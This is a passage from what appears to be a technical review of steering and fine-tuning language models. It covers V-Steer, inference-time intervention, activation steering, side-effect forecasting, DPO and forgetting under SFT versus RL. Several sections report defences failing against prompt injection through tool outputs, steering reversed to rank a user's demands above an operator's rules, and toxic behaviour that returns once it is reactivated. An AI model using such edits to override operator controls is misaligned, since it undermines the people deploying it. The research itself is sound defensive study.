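| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

V-Steer is ahead on three of the four models with the reminder, by less than two points each time, and on only one without it. Matching a trained method without any training is still a good result, particularly for an operator who can't afford to retrain a model.

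Results varied widely between tasks. On following formatting rules, V-Steer scored 70.8 with Llama 3.1 8B, and the best of three trained methods scored 64.9. On safety tasks, such as resisting a user who tries to take over the assistant, V-Steer scored 39.1 and the best trained method 85.5. Marking the whole system and user messages and adding the reminder raised V-Steer's score to 75.4. When the conflicting instruction came from text injected into a tool's output, V-Steer scored zero, and the reminder raised the score only to 11.0. V-Steer therefore offers little protection so far against instructions hidden in web pages or documents, which are among the main threats to AI agents.

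V-Steer also has side effects. Marking whole messages weakens the user's text even when it contains the question. Reducing the values for the user's text by three quarters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6. Reducing them by only a quarter kept the score at 64.2 and still raised obedience to the system prompt from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the system and user instructions agreed, the average score on IHEval fell by 2.0 points, but resistance to takeover attempts fell by 8.6.

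Very strong steering can inflate safety scores, because an attack also counts as a failure when the model writes nonsense. Zeng and colleagues saw signs of this at high strength. Steering all attention heads instead of only the selected ones gave slightly higher accuracy but raised the share of replies that fell into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%.

### Choosing the text to strengthen

These methods can strengthen only what is already in the prompt. If the restaurant's system prompt never mentions cold soups, no change in attention will make the model prefer them. Activation steering, however, can add a tendency that the prompt doesn't mention.

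Someone also has to specify which text should have priority. This is easy when the choice is between the system prompt and the user's message, because the prompt format already separates them. It is much harder when instructions and material are mixed. For IFEval, Venkateswaran and Contractor had another language model rewrite each prompt to separate the instructions from the task. Zeng and colleagues tried to find the conflicting spans automatically by grouping attention heads according to where they attend. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of obedience to the system prompt was 34.2% with this method and 82.9% when they marked the two whole messages instead.

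V-Steer can strengthen either of two conflicting instructions, not only the legitimate one. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues put both demands in the user's message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Llama 3.1 8B followed the chief executive 42.1% of the time. When they applied V-Steer in reverse, to weaken the chief executive's demand and strengthen the intern's, the figure dropped to 14.9%. They did this to counteract a bias towards authority, but someone with access to the cache could use the same edit to put a user's demands above the operator's rules.

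## Changing what attention heads and layers write

Besides reweighting attention, an engineer can change the vectors that heads and layers add to the residual stream, for example to make the restaurant's assistant more cheerful without adding an instruction to the prompt. Inference-time intervention changes the outputs of selected attention heads, and activation steering changes the residual stream at a chosen layer. Both methods require a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the desired behaviour.

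### Shifting selected heads towards the truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the idea that a model may hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true answers from false ones using LLaMA-7B's activations. The probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Part of this gap arises because a probe only has to choose between two labels and would score 50% by guessing.

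Their method, usually called ITI, has five steps:

1. The program feeds the model each question together with one possible answer, 5,918 pairs in all. It records the output $o_h$ of every head at the last token.
2. For each head, it trains a probe on four fifths of the pairs. The probe computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot o_h)$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is true.
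3. It ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on the remaining fifth and selects the top $K$.
4. For each selected head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones and scales the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u_h$.
5. While the model writes, the program shifts the head's output at every token:

$$o'_h = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,u_h$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along the direction, and $\alpha$ is the control strength. If $\sigma_h$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 15 and the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the program adds $(0.9, 1.2)$ to the head's output. An output of $(1, 2)$ becomes $(1.9, 3.2)$.

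The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than chance. Li and colleagues chose 48 of the 1,024 heads and a strength of 15, which moves each chosen head's output 15 standard deviations along its direction. This adds almost no computation because the added vector is the same at every step.

Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score is the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. In the table, the informative share is the main score divided by the truthful share. Alpaca and Vicuna are instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B.

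| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 97% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 47.1% | 77% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 100% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 49.1% | 89% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 99% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, ITI | 66.6% | 98% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 93% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, ITI | 88.6% | 84% | 74.0% |

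ITI doubled Alpaca's combined score, but on LLaMA-7B it did worse than putting example questions and answers in the prompt. Using both gave a score of 51.4%.

The loss of helpfulness is clearest in Vicuna, which became much more truthful but less informative. As Li and colleagues raised the strength of the intervention, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell. ITI also changed how the models continued ordinary web text, where nothing needed correcting. The KL divergence from the base model was 0.40 for LLaMA-7B and 1.41 for Vicuna, more than forbidding "hot" causes in the soup example.

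With the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B improved slightly on three other tests, including MMLU, where its score rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. Later results on a different kind of truthfulness are much weaker. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied requests that contain a false claim, such as a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity, when he won the prize for other work. They selected 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they were part of a task. ITI raised the correction rate from 0% to 12.7%, while a plain instruction to check the facts raised it to 20.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, ITI lowered the rate from 39.6% to 20.1% and more than halved the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

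These requests test whether a model points out an error, while TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids misconceptions in its own answers. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the "truthful" directions cover only part of what people mean by truthfulness.

### Does a behaviour depend on a few heads?

Li and colleagues got a better combined score by shifting only the selected heads (42.3%) than by shifting all of them (35.4%). This might suggest that truthfulness depends on a small group of heads. Researchers usually test such a claim with head ablation, which means setting a head's output to zero and running the model again. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that head, but if it survives, the head may be irrelevant or other heads may be able to produce the same behaviour. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore miss a behaviour that many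 heads share. Zero can also be an unusual output for a head, so some researchers use the head's average output instead.

Some attention heads copy information from distant parts of a long text. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that blocking these heads reduced accuracy at finding a single fact in a long document from 94.7% to 63.6%. The heads matter for this task, but the model can still find the fact most of the time without them.

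Even very similar tasks can differ in how concentrated a behaviour is within the model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model on two puzzles in which each move updates a hidden value of 0 or 1. The puzzles differ only in their update rules. In both, flipping the stored value inside the model usually changed its next answer. In one puzzle, cutting a single attention connection between two tokens removed 94% of this effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four connections together removed 68.7%.

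Changing a behaviour by editing certain heads is weak evidence that the behaviour comes from those heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the ITI experiment on Alpaca with 16 heads. Editing the heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than editing 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. They then replaced ITI's simple shift with an edit trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. With this stronger edit, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to training the output matrix of every attention layer. Of the 24 heads they edited one at a time, five worked as well as training all those matrices, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

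Probes therefore help find heads where ITI's particular shift works, but they don't show that truthfulness is located there, because a flexible enough edit can produce truthful answers when applied in many places in the network.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Activation steering doesn't require choosing heads at all. To make the restaurant's assistant cheerful, an engineer could run the model on prompts that call for cheerful answers and on similar prompts that call for gloomy ones. The program records the residual stream $h$ at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

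$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h(x_k^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h(x_k^{-})$$

What the two sets share, such as the topic, mostly cancels out. Any other difference between them stays in the vector, so if the cheerful examples are also longer, the vector may make the answers longer too.

The program then adds the vector to the stream while the model runs. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale it to length 1 and apply it at every token of the prompt and the answer:

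$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the control strength, and $\bar{n}$ adjusts for differences in scale between layers.

How well steering works depends heavily on the layer. Ong and colleagues tested which layers gave reliable control and chose layer 16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28 for their three models, all just before the middle. Chen and colleagues got the best results at layer 11 when they steered Qwen3.5-9B towards correcting false claims. Their explanation is that steering earlier disrupts basic processing, and steering later happens after the answer is set.

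The coefficient also needs tuning. Chen and colleagues found that values below 5 were too weak, values above 20 made the text worse, and 10 worked best. At 10, the model corrected 58.2% of the false claims, far more than with ITI or the plain instruction, but its MMLU-Pro score dropped from 77.6% to 61.0%. The same method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on that test, so the damage to one model is a poor guide to the effect on another.

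Knowing in advance whether a vector will be effective would save work. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation between a vector's success and the distance between the two sets of examples ($r = -0.045$). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure of how closely a concept at a given layer aligns with the model's output. Across 24 groups of concepts, its correlation with the largest effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Some concepts were present in a layer but not aligned with the output, and steering them there had no effect. The test measured a change in probability between two options, which is easier to achieve than a good long answer.

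### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, always steering at layer 15. For each behaviour they built a steering vector from 200 examples and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. The table compares the results of steering with those of a prompt that tells the same model whom or what to imitate.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
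| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works for general dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. The prompt "You are Marie Curie" contains no biography either, but it gets the model to retrieve what it learned in training, which the steering vector apparently doesn't do.

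Even where steering succeeded, it reduced relevance and coherence. Across all behaviours, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or more with prompting. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. As the coefficient increased, the behaviour scores rose up to a point and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell from the start.

The ranking of the categories is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate test of different coefficients, types of person reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of their order in the table. The study also steered only one model, at one layer, and another layer might suit the roles better.

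The most worrying result for safety is how easily steering brought out bad behaviour. It raised the score for hallucination (stating invented facts) by more than 60 points compared with prompting. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can do this without retraining the model.

Other studies show that a vector's success also depends on the task and prompts it is used on. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors carry over to a new task only if the trait fits naturally there, and that combining several vectors weakens each trait and makes the text less coherent. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered Gemma-3 12B towards acknowledging a cue in the prompt. The effect depended mainly on the questions and cues in the test, and much less on those used to build the vector. Some vectors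 had no effect on the dataset they came from but worked on another.

A vector's success or failure in one test may therefore not carry over to others. *Steering off Course* (2025) found three related methods extremely brittle across models and tasks. A later study tested more closely what steering with one of these, the function vector, does inside the model.

### A different answer or a different computation

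Suppose a model keeping a running total has just written "4", and an engineer changes the stored value to 5 without changing the text. If the model now computes from 5, "add 2" should give 7 and "subtract 1" should give 4. If the edit only pushed the model towards saying "7", it would say "7" both times.

Shih and colleagues applied this logic to their puzzles by flipping the stored value and then giving the model its next move. The model applied the move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the move, the answer changed to match. An edit can therefore change the value a model uses in its next computation, at least in a model trained to write out its state after every move.

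Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One task was translating English words into Spanish, with ten examples in each prompt. In some prompts, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", and added the vector to restore the right behaviour. The other task was changing verbs from the present to the past tense.

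Copying the activation from a correct prompt into a shuffled one did not work, and neither did a vector no larger than the natural difference between the two prompts. Both should have worked if the vector restores the model's normal state for the task. The table gives the gain in the right answer's log-probability over a wrong one's, as a percentage of the gain from copying the correct activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

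| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full size | 54% | 82% |

The full-size vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the right one, though a random vector did not. In Llama, only the right vector had a large effect. Steering seems to have worked by pushing the model very strongly rather than by recreating the state in which it normally does the task.

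Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. Copying one activation may also fail because later layers can still read the shuffled examples at other positions. Still, a model steered into the right answer may not behave as it normally would in later steps that depend on that answer.

### Readable but hard to change

A probe can read information from activations even where editing them has little effect. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. A probe on the activations at the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning could predict fairly well how decided it was about its next move, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a prediction based on length.

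Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move by editing the same activations. Adding a vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations at these tokens with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Changing the text of the reasoning was far more effective. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct always switched its preferred move when its confidence in the move it later made was below 70%. When that confidence was 95% or higher, the added sentence switched the preferred move in 62.5% of cases.

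The probe measured how decided the model was, while the edits tried to change which move it chose, so the mismatch is smaller than it first appears. *RealControlBench* (2026) gives a more direct example. On one instruction-following task, 650 heads had perfect probes, yet ITI scored 0.0%. Even a perfect probe can pick up superficial differences between the examples, so the edit still has to be tested.

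### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Most studies check a steering vector for a few side effects chosen in advance. Ong and colleagues measured side effects systematically on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviours, including conciseness, initiative and refusal, and found vectors that reliably produced 52, 52 and 47 of them in the three models, respectively.

They applied each vector to 96 prompts, from coding problems to borderline harmful requests. For every prompt they used five coefficients, within the range where the text stayed readable, and generated four answers at each. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They then fitted a line to how each score changed with the coefficient and averaged the slopes over the prompts. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

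Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of pairs, or about 22 to 33 other behaviours for each one steered. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

Many vectors made the answers either more elaborate or more terse, which affected initiative, depth of explanation and conciseness together. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

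The effects were often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

This is a problem for the usual check, which compares two vectors by the angle between them. The angle from A to B is the same as from B to A, so the check must predict the same effect in both directions. The best of several similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict how much it would affect refusal, so engineers can't assume that a vector is safe because it points away from that direction.

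### Forecasting side effects

To forecast side effects before steering, Ong and colleagues represent the two behaviours in a pair differently. The steered behaviour has its steering vector, and the affected behaviour has a probe that recognises it in the model's activations. The method uses only ordinary answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model, and works as follows:

1. The program records the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at a second layer, four or five layers later. A language model scores each answer on all 67 behaviours.
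2. For each behaviour $j$, the program trains a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts the score from the activations at the later layer.
3. It fits a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one.
4. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$, it passes the steering vector $v_i$ through the matrix and compares the result with the probe:

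$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A positive number predicts that behaviour $j$ will increase, and a negative one that it will decrease.

The forecast can be asymmetric. Suppose the vector for thoroughness is $(1, 0)$, the vector for disclosing uncertainty is $(0, 1)$, and $W$ leaves both unchanged. The vectors are at right angles, so their similarity is zero. If the probe for disclosing uncertainty is $(0.5, 1)$, steering towards thoroughness has a predicted effect of $+0.5$ on disclosing uncertainty. If the probe for thoroughness is $(1, -0.5)$, steering towards disclosing uncertainty has a predicted effect of $-0.5$ on thoroughness.

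Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on steered behaviours whose side effects they had not used to tune the method. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for these behaviours, counting only effects on behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
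| Forecast with $W$ and probes | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Agreement between two halves of the measurements | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast clearly improves on similarity but is far from the limit set by measurement noise. Copying from a similar behaviour works better, but only after someone has steered many other behaviours and measured the results. Most of the forecast's remaining error seems to come from the probes, because using the real change in activations instead of $W$ improved the forecast only a little.

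The method is better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The average effect of other vectors on the same behaviour was a more accurate predictor of size than the method was. An engineer who hasn't measured other vectors can still use the method's predictions to decide which behaviours to test first.

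All of these results depend on a language model's scores. A second model's scores agreed closely with the first's. Human raters also judged 15 of the main behaviours without knowing how the answers were produced, but their ordering matched the first model's on only four.

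## Changing the weights by training

In the tests by Bas and Novak, steering brought out general dispositions better than specific roles. Training can add skills as well as dispositions, and its effects stay in the model. At each step, the program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer wants. It then adjusts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The main training methods differ in how they define this loss.

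### Demonstrations, rewards and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, that is, prompts $x$ with a good answer $y^*$ for each. The loss adds up how improbable the model finds each token of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. If a demonstration continues "The soup is" with "cold", which has a probability of 0.245, this token adds 1.41 to the loss. The training step raises the logit of "cold" with a strength of $1 - 0.245 = 0.755$ and lowers the logits of "hot" and "salty" with strengths of 0.665 and 0.090. The loss doesn't separate the content of a demonstration from its style, so the model learns both.

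Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, and a program or a reward model scores them. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the usual objective, which training tries to maximise:

$$J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its size. Suppose "cold" has a reward of 1 and every other word has a reward of 0. A model that always writes "cold" has an average reward of 1 and a KL divergence of 1.41 from the base model. With $\beta = 0.05$ it scores 0.93, far above the base model's 0.245. With $\beta = 1$ it scores $-0.41$, which is worse than the base model. The model with the highest score has a closed form, which reweights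 the base model's answers by their reward.

GRPO, a common RL algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If one answer in four is right, the average reward is 0.25. Before rescaling, the right answer's advantage (its reward minus the average) is $+0.75$ and each wrong answer's is $-0.25$, so training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

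Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, without a separate reward model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

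averaged over all pairs, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Each fraction compares an answer's probability with what it was before training. Both fractions start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.626. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off after a smaller shift, which keeps the model closer to the base model. The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided that the rejected one loses more.

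### Training a small addition

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

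A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains two thin matrices with $4{,}096 \times 16$ numbers each, 131,072 in total, or 0.78% of the original. At rank 1, LoRA adds a single vector to the matrix's output, scaled by how well the input matches a second vector, so it resembles a steering vector whose strength varies with the input.

For GPT-3, adapting only the query and value matrices at a rank of 4 cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. After training, an engineer can add the update $BA$ to the original weights $W_0$ and run the model at its usual speed, and can later subtract $BA$ to restore $W_0$. Once $BA$ is added, requests for different tasks can't easily share a batch, because each task needs different weights.

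### How far a trained change reaches

SFT raises the probability of whatever the demonstrations contain, including text that the base model would almost never write. RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, but many small updates can add up to a large change. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the RL algorithm GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Countdown arithmetic puzzles by 60.4 percentage points.

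Training can also take the whole of a long answer into account. The SFT loss covers every token of the demonstration, and an RL reward can depend on the finished text, for instance on whether a story's ending fits its beginning. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) explains that SFT trains the model to continue the demonstration's text and not its own, so the model gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

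Finally, a trained change needs no instruction in the prompt and no added vector. These advantages follow from how training works, but training won't necessarily work better on a given task than a change made at generation time.

### What preference training changes inside

Toxic language is a good test for comparing training with direct edits, because both can reduce it. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, whose feed-forward networks contain 98,304 neurons. Each neuron has a fixed value vector, which it scales according to the input and adds to the residual stream. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic text and picked the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults.

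Training the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations lowered its average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme replies. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.34. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer, without training the model, lowered toxicity to 0.245 at a similar perplexity.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO had hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Instead, many tiny weight changes together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly. In their account, DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they could bring the toxicity back by reactivating those neurons. It is therefore doubtful that such training would keep a released model safe for long.

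Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this account on four models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in the model before DPO to their average activations after DPO, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. They then did the same for four much larger groups of neurons, covering all those that DPO had made less toxic on average. The table gives their results for two models. F1 measures how closely the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the real ones, and higher is better.

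| Change | Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Mistral 7B, toxicity | Mistral 7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.225 | 0.507 | 0.221 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.191 | 0.223 |
| 256 most toxic neurons | 0.488 | 0.225 | 0.455 | 0.232 |
| All four groups | 0.278 | 0.207 | 0.138 | 0.209 |
| Activation editing | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.202 |

The effect of DPO is therefore spread over many neurons. Slightly more than half of all neurons became less toxic after training and the rest became more toxic. The small difference between the two groups accounts for the improvement. The later study corrects the claim about which neurons matter but agrees that DPO barely alters the weights and leaves the toxic value vectors in place.

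The last row comes from a method that imitates DPO without training by shifting activations according to whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity. It matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models but had a lower F1 in each, so the advantage of training on this task was fewer side effects. Both studies generated only about 20 tokens per prompt, too few to show whether either change lasts through a long text.

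### Forgetting under full fine-tuning and LoRA

Training on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nothing in the SFT loss protects abilities that the demonstrations don't use.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. It measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and averaged 0.545 on those three tests. The model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% and averaged 0.617. On mathematical web pages, however, LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning (20.3% against 29.3% on school mathematics problems) and forgot almost as much. Neither method forgot much,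 perhaps because these pages contain a lot of ordinary English.

Models trained with LoRA at lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less. After training on programming questions and answers, they solved 35.8% of the problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at just under 50%.

A method that learns less should also forget less, so a fair comparison requires equal performance on the new task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the two methods this way on RoBERTa, a small older model, and found that LoRA still forgot less. At high learning rates, which make each training step larger, however, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning.

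The learning rate may matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, varied it for both methods and plotted learning against forgetting for every saved version of the model. For each LoRA version, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held only when they used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that had trained the base model. They also reproduced the earlier result when they chose only the learning rate that was best for the new task. Their test on Llama-2-7B used mathematical data, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning slightly preferable. For code, the evidence against LoRA comes only from the much smaller GPT-2.

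### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown. They took the SFT demonstrations from a larger Llama model and kept only correct answers. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

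| Model and task | SFT, gain | SFT, drop | GRPO, gain | GRPO, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

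GRPO caused about as little forgetting without the KL penalty, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval, so the penalty does not seem to explain the difference from SFT in most cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model as it currently is. Their evidence is that SFT also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and was trained on the correct ones. Using only answers from the original model was not enough.

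Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why on-policy data might help. Many different output distributions can solve the same task. RL reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the base model, while SFT pulls the model towards the distribution that produced the demonstrations. They tested this by training a small network to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. The KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting well ($R^2 = 0.96$). In language models the fit was weaker ($R^2 = 0.71$), and Chen and colleagues report that the relationship doesn't always hold.

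With the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the correct labelling closest to the base model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On this account, forgetting depends on how far the demonstrations are from what the base model would already produce, and other results fit this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple linear model that correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting when training also fits their style. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B learned a science task faster with SFT than with RL, but that SFT disrupted more of the attention heads behind older abilities.

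Joshi and colleagues dispute that SFT has to cause so much forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tools and compared two SFT runs. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but preserved 9.27 points more on older ones. The new task had only 97 test questions, so the difference there was about one question. They also repeated the case in which Llama 3.1 8B had lost 38.5 points. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

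Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, using answers from the original model as training data, and found that the model learned too little. Shenfeld and colleagues had trained dozens of models with different settings, and RL still did better. The dispute isn't settled, but the largest drops in the table are probably due more to the settings than to SFT. Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy method was less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, although it also needed tuning. For a restaurant fine-tuning its assistant, the easiest precaution is to test old abilities along with the new one and choose the learning rate based on both.

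### Less attention to the user's text

Some abilities that seem lost after training are still there. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long passage and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most of the models made more errors after instruction tuning than before. Most of the errors disappeared when the researchers removed the chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. With the template, the attention heads they examined gave less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's.

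The template thus triggers part of what the model learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training examples the model could answer from memory. By their measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three common datasets made the model rely heavily on the user's text.

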